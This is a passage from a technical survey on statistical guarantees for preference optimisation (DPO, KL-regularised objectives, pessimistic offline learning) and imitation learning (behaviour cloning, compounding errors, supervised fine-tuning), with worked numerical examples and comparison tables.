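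With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.06, the ratio γ/α is 0.2. For a pair with a clear winner, the worst-case objective is highest when the policy's implicit rewards give that response an 80% chance of winning. For an uncertain pair, the objective is highest at 50%. DPO, by contrast, can keep increasing the likelihood of a single comparison by pushing the winner's chance towards 100%.

The guarantee limits the regularised gap to at most order

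(C_comp/β) · ( approximation error + conformal uncertainty + (d + log(1/δ))/n_opt ),

where d measures the complexity of the policy class and n_opt is the number of unlabelled pairs. The conformal uncertainty depends on γ/α, on the number of calibration comparisons, and on how often the prediction sets are inconclusive. The coefficient C_comp measures errors in the reward difference between a response from the optimal regularised policy and a response from a candidate policy, and it takes the worst case over all candidates in Π. LatentCP-DPO is pessimistic about the preferences in each pair, but its guarantee still depends on the coverage of every policy in the class.

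Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. When γ is below α/2, there are comparison problems in which the method's regularised gap is at least a constant times

d/n_opt + (1 − 2γ/α)²·(γ + 1/n_cal),

where n_cal is the number of calibration comparisons. This happens with probability at least 1/16, given a pilot outcome that has a positive but possibly small probability. The first term shrinks as the number of unlabelled pairs grows, but the second doesn't. For α = 0.3 and γ = 0.06, it is at least about 0.02 before multiplying by the constant, however large the samples are. The uncertainty sets moderate even preferences that the pilot has learned correctly, so the method has a lasting bias. A separate example shows this bias without the condition on the pilot.

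In synthetic ranking problems, the regularised gap first fell as n_opt grew and then levelled off above zero, as the theory suggests. The main language-model experiment, with Qwen3-8B, mostly measured how precisely the trained model could predict human rankings. At the same target coverage, its prediction sets were 2.8% smaller than DPO's, and its accuracy on pairs was almost the same (66.6% compared with 66.5%). This experiment is weak evidence about overoptimisation, which concerns the quality of the responses the model generates.

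### Comparing the guarantees

The table sets out which gap each result bounds and which policies the data must cover.

| Method | Gap | Policies the data must cover | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | regularised | all | accurate implicit reward on the data |
| Online RLHF | regularised | all with KL divergence up to 2R′/β | bounded reward model |
| χPO | ordinary | the comparator | π_ref generated the responses |
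| DPO with supervised loss | ordinary | the comparator | convex reward class; a known policy that the data cover |
| PEPO | regularised | the comparator | finite, small sets of prompts and responses |
| LatentCP-DPO | regularised | all in the class, measured by reward error | correct preference model; lasting bias |

Adding β·KL(π*‖π_ref) to a bound on the regularised gap gives a bound on the ordinary gap. If the comparator π* has a KL divergence of 10 from π_ref, the added term is 1 when β = 0.1, which equals the whole reward range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, the term is only 0.1, but the factor 1/β in the LatentCP-DPO bound becomes ten times larger. PEPO's 1/√n bound doesn't depend on β, so a small β keeps the added term small without loosening that bound.

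## The gap when the objective includes a KL penalty

Some guarantees for direct preference optimisation and related methods bound the regularised gap, which counts the KL penalty as part of the score. This gap can shrink like 1/n as the number n of records grows, whereas the ordinary gap shrinks only like 1/√n in the worst case. The faster rate is consistent with the finding that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, because the two results measure different losses.

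### The regularised gap as a divergence

Let J_β(π) = J(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) be the regularised objective, and let π*_β be the policy that maximises it. The regularised gap of a learned policy π̂ is

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂).

With a single step, this gap has a simple exact form. As in the derivation of DPO, we can write the reward in terms of π*_β and its normalising factor Z(x):

r(x, y) = β·log(π*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

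If we substitute this for the reward in J_β(π), the two terms that contain π_ref cancel, which leaves

J_β(π) = β·E[log Z(x)] − β·KL(π‖π*_β)

for every policy π. The divergence is zero when π = π*_β, and therefore

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) = β·KL(π̂‖π*_β).

Suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards 1 and 0, π_ref gives each half the time, and β = 1. The regularised optimum gives the better response with probability σ(1), or about 73%. The table shows the results when the learner estimates the reward difference and returns the regularised optimum for its estimate. The ordinary gap is measured against the policy that always gives the better response.

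| Estimated difference | Probability of the better response | Regularised gap | Ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69.0% | 0.0042 | 0.310 |
| 0.9 | 71.1% | 0.0010 | 0.289 |
| 1.0 (exact) | 73.1% | 0 | 0.269 |

Halving the error from 0.2 to 0.1 divides the regularised gap by about four but hardly changes the ordinary gap. With an estimate of 0.8, the learner collects 0.041 less reward than the regularised optimum, but it stays closer to π_ref, so its penalty is 0.037 smaller. These two differences nearly cancel because π*_β maximises a smooth objective, and small changes in the policy near the maximum have little effect on the objective.

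### Why the error enters squared

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turn this observation into a general bound. If π̂ is the regularised optimum for an estimated reward r̂, then

regularised gap ≤ (1/β)·E[(r̂ − r)²], with responses drawn from π_γ,

where π_γ is the regularised optimum for some weighted average of r and r̂. The mean squared error of a reward estimate on its own data usually shrinks like 1/n, so the gap does too if the data cover π_γ.

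If there are two responses and the estimated difference between their rewards is off by e, the regularised gap is at most e²/(8β). If the learner sees n/2 rewards for each response, with noise of standard deviation 1, the mean squared error of the estimated difference is 4/n, so the expected regularised gap is at most 0.5/(βn). If the true difference is 1.5/√n, a learner that always gives the response with the higher observed average reward picks the wrong one about 23% of the time, so its expected ordinary gap is about 0.34/√n. With n = 10,000 and β = 1, the expected regularised gap is at most 0.00005, and the expected ordinary gap is about 0.0034.

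Earlier analyses of the regularised gap gave only a 1/√n rate because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, they used the three-part decomposition and bounded the errors in the values of π*_β and π̂ separately, by the mean absolute error of the reward estimate. In the example with an estimate of 0.8, the learner underestimates the value of π*_β by 0.146 and the value of π̂ by 0.138, but only the difference of 0.008 affects the gap. The errors nearly cancel because the KL penalty ensures that a small change in the estimated reward leads to only a small change in the policy.

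The same smoothness rules out the exponential rates that the ordinary gap can have when one response is clearly better. The learner can minimise the ordinary gap by identifying the best response, but to minimise the regularised gap it must also estimate how much better that response is than the others, because π*_β gives each response a probability that depends on the differences in reward. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small ε, some problems require at least order log|𝓡|/(βε) records to reach a regularised gap of ε, where 𝓡 is the class of candidate reward functions.

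### From uniform coverage to coverage of one policy

The policy π_γ depends on the estimated reward, so nobody knows in advance which responses it will favour. The 2024 analysis therefore requires the data to cover every response. Its coefficient D² compares how large the squared difference between two candidate reward functions can be on a single response with their squared difference on the data. For a linear reward with d features, D² can be as low as about d if the data cover all feature directions well. A purely offline learner needs on the order of D²·log|𝓡|/(βε) records.

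The algorithm that Zhao and colleagues propose in that paper collects data in two stages, so it is not purely offline. It first collects rewards for responses from π_ref and trains an intermediate policy. It then collects rewards for responses from this policy and refits the reward to all the data. The first stage needs about D²/β² records and the second about 1/(βε), each multiplied by log|𝓡|. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the total is 11,000 times the logarithm, compared with 100,000 times for the offline learner. The first stage makes the reward estimate accurate to within β everywhere, so the final policy can't differ much from the intermediate one, and poor coverage increases only the number of records needed in the first stage.

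An offline learner can reduce the coverage requirement by being pessimistic, because overestimating a bad response's reward can cause a much larger gap than underestimating it. In the earlier example of a bad response that π_ref gives one time in 10,000, the learner that overestimated the response's reward by 1 has a regularised gap of about 0.75. If it had underestimated the reward by 1 instead, its regularised gap would be about 0.00000001, since the regularised optimum almost never gives the response.

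Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, build a proof on this asymmetry. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, fits the reward by least squares, subtracts a penalty so that the estimate is below the true reward with high probability, and returns the regularised optimum for the result. Moving from π*_β towards π̂ now takes probability away from the responses with the largest underestimates. The mean squared error is therefore highest under π*_β itself, and π*_β can replace π_γ in the bound. The required number of records is of order

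D*²·log|𝓡|/(βε),

where D*² averages the coverage coefficient over the responses of π*_β instead of taking the worst response.

A lower bound in the same paper shows that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. If C* is the largest ratio of π*_β to π_ref, there are problems in which every algorithm needs at least on the order of C*·log|𝓡|/(βε) records for small ε. The upper and lower bounds use different coefficients, so they do not match exactly. In simulations with two actions, KL-PCB's gap fell at roughly the predicted 1/n rate and was larger when π_ref covered the regularised optimum less well.

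### Fast rates without pessimism

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the density ratio of π*_β to π_ref is at most e^(1/β), so data from π_ref always cover π*_β to some extent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this bound instead of pessimism in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their offline algorithm fits a reward function to comparisons by maximum likelihood and returns the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective for that reward. The bound also applies to π_γ, so the mean squared error under π_γ is at most e^(1/β) times the error under π_ref.

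For responses drawn from π_ref, their theorem requires about

6·e^(2/β + 1)·log(|𝓡|/δ)/(βε)

comparisons. The data only have to cover π_ref, because the exponential factor pays for everything else. With β = 1, the number is about 120·log(|𝓡|/δ)/ε. With β = 0.1, it is about 80 billion times log(|𝓡|/δ)/ε. For preferences that no reward function explains, the exponent rises to 8/β.

This result also applies to DPO if the policies it searches are exactly the regularised optima for the reward functions in 𝓡. DPO then has a 1/n rate for the regularised gap, but the bound includes an exponential factor that makes it useless at small β. Wu and colleagues tested greedy estimation only in small online simulations with β = 1, where it did slightly worse than optimistic methods. These experiments provide little evidence about its performance at smaller β.

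Greedy estimation can fail when β is small. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, gives an example with a single decision, which we can describe as a choice of drugs. Doctors choose the main drug half of the time, and it cures three quarters of patients. The rest of the time, they choose at random among rare drugs that each cure half of patients. There are so many rare drugs that each appears about once in the data. A substantial share of them cured their only patient, so the greedy learner rates these drugs above the main one and gives them at least half of the probability.

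The greedy learner's expected regularised gap is then at least 9% of the largest possible reward, even though the data cover the regularised optimum well. The number of rare drugs grows with the dataset, so more data don't remove the problem. The theorem requires β to be at most about 1/35 of the largest possible reward, and even smaller for very large datasets. On the same examples, the loss of Liu's pessimistic algorithm tends to zero. Song and colleagues had conjectured a failure of this kind for preference data, but the drug example uses observed rewards.

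### What happens when the penalty is weak

A bound proportional to 1/(βn) becomes useless as β approaches zero. Ji and colleagues determine what happens instead when the learner estimates the reward of each action separately. With S contexts and A actions, the smallest gap that an algorithm can guarantee is, up to logarithms,

min( SAC*/(βn), √(SAC*/n) ).

The two expressions are equal at β = √(SAC*/n), which is 0.1 when SAC* = 1,000 and n = 100,000. With these values, the formula gives a gap of 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at every β up to 0.1. A weak penalty adds too little curvature to help, so the problem is about as hard as it is without a penalty.

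The proof for strong penalties shows why the number of actions matters. Half of the actions each have a reward slightly above or slightly below 1/2, and there are too few records to tell which. The regularised optimum gives every action some probability, so a mistake about any action adds to the gap. Without a penalty, the learner would only have to find one good action.

When the penalty is weak, the factor A partly offsets a smaller coverage coefficient. Suppose π_ref chooses uniformly among 90 actions, and 30 of them are tied for best. A policy that always takes the same best action has a coefficient of 90. As β approaches zero, π*_β spreads its probability evenly over all 30, so its coefficient approaches 3. Ji and colleagues show that problems of this kind still have a worst-case gap of order √(A/n), up to logarithms. A low C* for the regularised optimum therefore doesn't guarantee a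 small gap.

### Other divergences

The rate and the coverage condition both depend on the choice of penalty. For the χ²-divergence, Zhao et al. (2025) show that the regularised gap is at most of order E_ref[(r̂ − r)²]/β. The squared error is averaged under π_ref itself, so the learner needs only about log|𝓡|/(βε) records, with no coverage coefficient, and does not need pessimism. The gap in this result includes the χ²-penalty, which strongly discourages policies from moving far from π_ref. In the simulations, consistent with the theory, the χ²-regularised gap for large samples hardly depended on how well π_ref covered the good actions.

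The forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the responses of π_ref instead of those of the new policy, so it penalises a policy for dropping them. Its optimum has the form

π(y|x) = β·π_ref(y|x)/(λ(x) − r(x, y)),

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with two responses and β = 0.1, this policy gives the worse response 4.8% of the time, compared with about 0.005% under the usual penalty.

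However, forward KL protects less against rare responses. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and β = 0.5. Under the forward penalty, the optimal policy gives that response about half the time, however rarely π_ref gives it. Under the usual penalty, its probability rises by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the first 1/n bounds for this penalty, again with a pessimistic algorithm. When the learner estimates every action separately, it needs at most of order SA(C*)²/(βε) records, where C* is the coverage coefficient of the forward-KL optimum. The paper's lower bound is of order SA/(βε), so the exact dependence on C* remains open. As with the usual penalty, the slow rate returns when β is small.

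### Several steps and random transitions

With several steps, the regularised gap is still β times a KL divergence, but the divergence now compares the distributions of whole trajectories under π̂ and π*_β. Liu proves this identity for discounted processes with random transitions and uses it to find how much data an offline learner needs. Let K be the number of state-action pairs, H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, and C the largest occupancy ratio of π*_β to the data. For small ε, every algorithm needs at least of order

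KCH³/(ε·max(ε, β))

recorded transitions on some problems with C of at least 4. This bound has the same form as the result of Ji and colleagues for bandits, with an additional factor of H³.

A pessimistic form of value iteration needs only this many transitions, up to logarithmic factors, when β is at least 1.4H. The best earlier upper bound, for a finite-horizon version of the problem, grew with H⁷. But β ≥ 1.4H is a very strong penalty. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so H is the largest possible total reward, and π*_β then never makes an action more than about twice as likely as π_ref does. For weaker penalties, Liu gives a bound that grows with H⁴, or with H³ once every relevant state-action pair appears often enough in the data.

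These bounds contain the coefficient C, which is hard to control when transitions are random. If transitions are deterministic and the number of steps is fixed, π*_β makes no trajectory more than e^(H/β) times as likely as π_ref does. The same bound holds for a language model that writes a single response, with H replaced by the range of the total reward. When transitions are random, the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities can be much larger.

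For example, in a long chain of states, the learner can go on or quit at each state. Quitting earns nothing. Going on leads half of the time to a state with the highest possible value, H, and half of the time to the next state in the chain. If π_ref goes on half of the time and β = H, then, ignoring discounting, the regularised optimum goes on about 67% of the time, or 1.34 times as often as π_ref. It goes on more often because each step might reach the valuable state. On a path that passes 20 states without reaching it, these ratios multiply to about 350, although e^(H/β) is only 2.7.

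Liu shows that paths with such large ratios must be rare even under the optimum. An event with probability p under π*_β has a probability of at least

e^(−2.75·H/β)·p^(1 + 6H/β)

under π_ref. If β = 10H, an event with p = 1% has a probability of at least 0.05% under π_ref. If β = H, the guaranteed probability is only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. In the range β ≥ 1.4H, this inequality is enough for the pessimistic algorithm to learn from π_ref's own trajectories without any separate coverage assumption. The number of transitions is then roughly proportional to (1/ε)^(1 + 6H/β).

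Some increase in the power of 1/ε is necessary, but the increase proven necessary is much smaller, with 6 replaced by a constant that may be only 0.045. This smaller increase becomes noticeable only when H/ε exceeds about ten million. Liu also acknowledges that the constants in the upper bounds are very large. At the sample sizes in the paper's simulations, the bounds exceed the loss from returning π_ref, so a practitioner can use the results to understand how the gap scales but not to decide how many trajectories to collect.

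### From the regularised gap to the ordinary gap

A small regularised gap only guarantees a high expected reward if the penalty for the comparator is also small. For any comparator π, adding and subtracting the penalties gives

J(π) − J(π̂) = [J_β(π) − J_β(π̂)] + β·KL(π‖π_ref) − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref).

The bracket is at most the regularised gap, because no policy has a higher J_β than π*_β. The last term is never positive, so

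J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ regularised gap + β·KL(π‖π_ref).

In the first example, the policy that always gives the better response has a KL divergence of ln 2 from π_ref, so the bound on the ordinary gap is 0.004 + 0.693, or about 0.70. The true gap is 0.31. More data can reduce only the first term of the bound. If β stays at 1, the ordinary gap never falls below 0.27.

Lowering β shrinks the second term but raises the bound on the first. With two responses and n noisy rewards, the sum is at most

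0.5/(βn) + β·ln 2.

The bound is smallest at β = 1/√(2n·ln 2), where it is about 1.2/√n. With n = 10,000, β = 0.0085 and the bound is 0.012. More generally, if the regularised gap is at most C/(βn) for a fixed C, the best β gives a bound of 2·√(C·KL(π‖π_ref)/n) on the ordinary gap. This is again a 1/√n rate, and no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate for the ordinary gap in the worst case.

The calculation is optimistic because the coverage coefficient usually changes as β falls. Suppose π_ref gives response A, which has a reward of 0.5, half of the time, and response B, which has a reward of 1, once in a million times. Every other response has a reward of 0. The developer would be satisfied with a policy that always gives A, and that policy has a coverage coefficient of 2.

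| β | β·KL for always giving A | Largest ratio of π*_β to π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 290 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 42,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 970,000 |

As the penalty weakens, the regularised optimum moves from A to B. The guarantee for the regularised gap then requires the data to cover B, even if the developer only wanted to do as well as A. So "single-policy coverage" in the fast-rate theorems means coverage of π*_β. Huang and colleagues, who argue that KL is too weak, instead ask for a guarantee against any comparator that the data cover.

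The algorithms differ too. KL-PCB subtracts a penalty for uncertainty in addition to the KL penalty, and DPO does not. If b(x, y) is a penalty that exceeds the error in each reward estimate, the earlier argument for lower confidence bounds gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·E_π[b(x, y)] + β·KL(π‖π_ref).

This bound requires coverage only of the comparator, and β can be arbitrarily small. But the protection comes from b, which shrinks like 1/√n. For greedy methods such as DPO, the KL penalty is the only protection, and its guarantee weakens by a factor of e^(2/β), which grows as β falls.

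With the χ²-penalty, the regularised gap doesn't depend on coverage, but the ordinary gap we derive from it also does. If the penalty is β·½χ²(π‖π_ref), its value for the comparator π is β(C^π − 1)/2, where C^π is the average density ratio. Adding this to a regularised gap of order log|𝓡|/(βn) and choosing the best β gives an ordinary gap of order √(C^π·log|𝓡|/n), which depends on coverage in the same way as the χPO guarantee.

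### Which gap to use

The choice between the two gaps depends on whether the developer would keep the penalty if the true reward were known exactly. A developer might keep it because π_ref produces varied and fluent text, and the reward doesn't measure these qualities. Divergence from π_ref is then undesirable in itself, β sets its weight against the reward, and the regularised gap measures the loss that the developer cares about. The 1/n rates then apply directly, and giving the worse response 27% of the time in the first example is not a mistake.

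If the developer would drop the penalty once the true reward was known, the penalty serves only to limit the damage from errors in the estimated reward. The ordinary gap is then the right measure, and a bound on the regularised gap is incomplete without the term β·KL(π‖π_ref).

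## Demonstrations: the gap to the demonstrator

Rewards and comparisons tell a learner something about which actions are good. A demonstration shows only what the demonstrator did. The natural comparator is therefore the demonstrator's own policy, π_E, and the imitation gap is

J(π_E) − J(π̂).

The gap to an optimal policy π* also includes the demonstrator's own shortfall:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_E)] + [J(π_E) − J(π̂)].

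Suppose the best treatment would cure every patient, a doctor cures 80% of them, and a policy trained on the doctor's decisions cures 77%. The imitation gap is 0.03 and the gap to the optimum is 0.23. More demonstrations from the same doctor can reduce only the 0.03. Imitation theory does not cover the other 0.20, which is the doctor's own gap to the optimum, and most of its theorems hold no matter how bad the demonstrator is.

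### Why the learner needs no rewards

Let P_π be the distribution of whole trajectories under policy π, and suppose that the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and R. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Then

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ R·TV(P_E, P_π̂),

where P_E is the demonstrator's trajectory distribution. We can run the two policies side by side so that they produce the same trajectory with probability 1 − TV. Identical trajectories earn identical rewards, and in the remaining cases the learner loses at most R. With R = 1 and a distance of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.05.

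The inequality holds for every reward function with this range, so the learner doesn't have to know which one applies. It is also tight, because the two sides are equal when the reward is R for trajectories more likely under π_E than under the learner's policy and 0 for all others. A learner that knows nothing about the reward can therefore guarantee a small gap only by matching the demonstrator's distribution.

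The comparator here is the demonstrator that produced the data, so its coverage coefficient is exactly 1 and does not appear in this bound. This holds even for long responses, where other comparators can have coefficients above 10¹⁷.

### Compounding errors

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in the states the demonstrator visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the learned policy's actions affect which states it reaches, so small prediction errors can compound.

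For example, suppose a car earns 1 for each of 100 steps that it spends on the road. The learner steers like the human driver except for an error with probability 0.001 at each step. After its first error the car is in a ditch, which no demonstration shows, and it earns nothing more. An error at the first step costs 100, an error at the second costs 99, and so on, so the expected loss is

100·0.001 + 99·0.001·0.999 + 98·0.001·0.999² + … ≈ 4.9.

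For a per-step error rate ε and a horizon H, this sum is at most of order εH², which is 10 here. If the car could return to the road immediately after an error, each error would add at most 1 to the loss, and the expected loss would be at most εH = 0.1.

The smaller figure requires a low error rate in the states that the learner visits, including those it reaches by mistake. Cloning provides no data about the states reached by mistake. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011, collects this data by letting the learner drive while the expert labels each state with the right action. Its guarantee replaces one factor of H with μ, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. In the example, μ is 100 if the car stays in the ditch and 1 if it can return at once.

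The quadratic bound is tight for a policy with a given error rate. It doesn't determine how many demonstrations a learner needs, because the error rate depends on the data. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that cloning learns the demonstrator's policy perfectly from one trajectory in the process that Ross and Bagnell used to show that the bound is tight.

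### The limits for small state spaces

Rajaraman and colleagues determined how the imitation gap depends on the number n of demonstrated trajectories when the learner treats each of S states separately at each step. If the demonstrator is deterministic, cloning copies the observed action wherever it can and errs only in states that no demonstration reached. A state that the demonstrator visits with probability p is missing from all n trajectories with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected error rate. This is never more than about 0.37/n. The error rate is therefore at most about 0.37·S/n, and compounding turns it into an expected gap of order

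SH²/n.

No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it interacts with the process for n episodes and gets the demonstrator's advice in every state it visits. In a state it has never seen, the learner has no data on which action the demonstrator would take or where each action leads, and one wrong guess can forfeit all the remaining reward.

With 1,000 states and 20 steps, reaching an expected gap of 1 out of 20 takes on the order of 400,000 trajectories. The earlier offline reinforcement learning example, with the same S and H, needed 40 million for the same gap. That learner had rewards, but in the worst case only a fifth of its data came from the policy it was trying to match.

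A learner can do better if it knows the transition probabilities. Rajaraman and colleagues propose an algorithm that copies the demonstrator in states that appear in the demonstrations. In other states, it chooses actions so that it visits each state about as often as the demonstrator does. Its gap is of order SH^1.5/n for deterministic demonstrators, which reduces the number of trajectories needed in the example to about 90,000. They also prove a lower bound of order SH/n for this setting. A language model's transitions are also known, but the algorithm's bound isn't useful there because it is proportional to the number of possible texts.

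If the demonstrator chooses actions at random, copying the observed frequencies still gives an expected gap of order SH²/n, up to a factor of log n. This gap shrinks faster than the 1/√n error in the frequencies because errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged over datasets. Suppose a demonstrator chooses equally often between action A, with a reward of 1, and action B, with a reward of 0. After 100 demonstrations, the learner's frequency of A is 50% on average, so its expected gap is zero. But in about 18% of datasets the frequency is 45% or less, and the gap is at least 0.05. A high-probability bound for random demonstrators therefore has to shrink more slowly than a bound in expectation.

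### Removing the extra factor of the horizon

Quadratic growth in H looks discouraging for language models, which take hundreds or thousands of steps per response. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of it disappears when all steps share the same parameters. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which minimises the sum of

−log π(a|s)

over all the recorded actions. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Minimising the loss is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's whole trajectory distribution.

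The standard theory of maximum likelihood measures the result by the squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions over trajectories τ is

D²(P, Q) = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))².

If the demonstrator's policy belongs to a class Π of |Π| policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(P_π̂, P_E) ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues prove that the imitation gap is at most 4R·D², and hence of order R·log(|Π|/δ)/n, with no explicit dependence on the horizon.

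The proof counts trajectories with at least one mistake instead of counting mistakes. Let ρ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere along a trajectory. A trajectory without disagreement loses nothing, and any other loses at most R, so the gap is at most R·ρ. The value of ρ is the same whether the learner or the demonstrator controls the process, since the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The analysis can therefore switch from the learner's states to the demonstrator's without any extra factor. Finally, ρ is at most 4D².

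In the driving example, with an error rate of 0.001 per step, about 10% of trajectories contain a mistake, so the gap can be close to 10. If only 0.1% of trajectories contained a mistake, the gap would be at most 0.1, even though each mistake could still lose all 100 points. The improvement in this analysis comes from a better estimate of how many trajectories contain a mistake.

### Deterministic and random demonstrators

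The rate depends on the demonstrator, as two examples show. If the demonstrator always takes action A and the learner takes B 1% of the time, both the total variation distance and D² are about 0.01. If the demonstrator takes each action half the time and the learner takes A 51% of the time, the total variation distance is again 0.01, but D² is only 0.0001. A single recorded action can rule out a candidate policy that never takes it, but distinguishing a 50% probability from a 51% one takes thousands of records.

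For random demonstrators, the bound of Foster and colleagues is of order

√( σ²·log(|Π|/δ)/n ) + R·log n·log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward. It is the expected sum, over the steps, of (V^E − Q^E)², the squared difference between the value of a state and the value of the action taken there, both under π_E. It never exceeds R². A demonstrator who chooses at random between equally good actions has σ² = 0, and the faster rate returns.

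The table gives the worst-case rates, ignoring constants and logarithms of n. Π_h is the class of candidate policies for a single step.

| Demonstrator and policy class | Total reward at most 1 | Reward up to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, shared parameters | log\|Π\|/n | H·log\|Π\|/n |
| Deterministic, separate policy at each step | H·log\|Π_h\|/n | H²·log\|Π_h\|/n |
| Random, shared parameters | √(log\|Π\|/n) | H·√(log\|Π\|/n) |

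The second row agrees with the tabular limit. A learner that fits a separate policy for each step learns H policies, so log|Π| is itself proportional to H. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so it belongs in the first or third row, as long as the policy class doesn't have to grow with the length of the task.

In general, querying the demonstrator can't improve the rates for shared parameters. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm, online or offline, has an expected gap of at least order H/n, although no single mistake lowers the total reward by more than 1. A similar lower bound of order √(σ²/n) holds for random demonstrators. Interaction can still help in particular problems. In one of their examples, the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random rule, but the second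 action can correct any first action. DAgger needs to learn only the simple correction, whereas an offline learner must learn the complicated rule.

The main assumption is realisability, meaning that Π contains π_E. If even the best policy in Π errs in a fraction ε of the demonstrator's states, the guarantee for cloning by minimising the number of errors contains the term RH·ε, which reintroduces the extra horizon factor. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study robots that can't copy a human demonstrator everywhere because they lack some of the human's senses or movements. They argue that such a learner has to interact with its environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes it can recover from.

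Foster and colleagues tested their prediction with neural networks that imitated other networks of the same design, so that realisability held. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep the total fixed. The imitation gap hardly changed with the horizon in the walking task and shrank slightly in Beamrider. In a third task, a small transformer had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, and the gap grew with the length of the sequence. The size of the demonstrator network's weights also grew. Foster and colleagues take this as a sign that longer sequences need a more complex policy, which fits their theory, but weight size is a rough measure of complexity.

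### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning minimises this logarithmic loss over the tokens of the demonstrated responses. If each response receives a single reward between 0 and 1, then R = 1 and the bound does not depend on the response's length. For a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, the imitation gap is the difference between the demonstrator's success rate and the model's.

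Length matters indirectly, because a longer response has more places for a mistake. A model that departs from a deterministic demonstrator with probability 0.001 at each token departs somewhere in about 18% of 200-token responses, so the gap could be as large as 0.18. But training on whole responses directly controls the fraction of responses that depart, and if the class of policies stays the same, the theorem's bound on that fraction is no larger at 2,000 tokens than at 200.

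Human writers are not deterministic, and a dataset usually contains the work of many of them. σ² is zero if they differ only in wording that readers like equally well, but it is large if some know the answer and others don't, and then the slower rate applies. If log(|Π|/δ) = 1,000 and the target gap is 0.01, learning from a deterministic demonstrator requires 100,000 responses, ignoring constants and logarithms of n, while learning from one with σ = 0.5 requires 2.5 million.

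These numbers are hard to relate to real datasets because nobody knows the right value of log|Π|. InstructGPT's contractors wrote demonstrations for 13,000 prompts, and with that many the deterministic bound is below 1 only if log(2|Π|/δ) is less than about 1,600. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, counting every parameter setting as a separate policy makes log|Π| about 11 billion. Fine-tuning probably keeps the model close to its starting point and so explores far fewer policies, but the count in the theorem doesn't reflect that.

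The guarantee also holds only when tokens are sampled from the trained policy's own probabilities. A developer who always picks the most likely token deploys a different policy, which may do better or worse than the demonstrator.

### Data that are almost all expert

Many datasets mix expert decisions with worse ones. Rashidinejad and colleagues treat imitation and offline reinforcement learning as two ends of a scale measured by C*, the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. At C* = 1, all the data come from an optimal policy. The data include rewards, so a learner can use the pessimistic LCB rule.

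In a contextual bandit with S ≥ 2 states and N records, that rule has an expected gap of order

√( S(C* − 1)/N ) + S/N,

ignoring logarithms, and a lower bound of the same order shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The second term comes from states in which the learner has never seen the optimal action. It is the same as the cloning bound with H = 1. The first term is zero for pure expert data and dominates once C* exceeds 1 + S/N.

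With 100 states and a million records, the formula gives 0.0001 at C* = 1, 0.0011 at C* = 1.01 and about 0.01 at C* = 2. So when 1% of the recorded actions come from another source, the bound can be eleven times larger than for pure expert data. Cloning with the logarithmic loss would reproduce that 1%, so if those actions earn 1 less than the expert's, the cloned policy's gap stays at 0.01 with any number of records. The pessimistic rule can use the rewards to discard those actions, and it doesn't require knowing C* in advance.

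The results are less complete for problems with several steps. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a rate of 1/N only for C* below 1 + 1/N, where at most about one record in the dataset comes from anything but the optimal policy. For larger C*, their bound is of order √(C*/N) when the number of states and the horizon are fixed. They conjecture that pessimism gives a smooth transition between the two rates in these problems too.

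### Noisy demonstrators and on-policy distillation

According to the 2024 theory, querying the demonstrator doesn't help in the worst case, so it is unclear why on-policy distillation often works better than supervised fine-tuning. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates its own responses, and a teacher model gives its own prediction for each token. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that distillation also works better when the student and the teacher have the same architecture, so the student being too small to copy the teacher doesn't fully explain the advantage.

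They suggest that the comparator should be different. Suppose the available teacher is a corrupted version of a clean expert π_E:

π_η = (1 − η)·π_E + η·ν,

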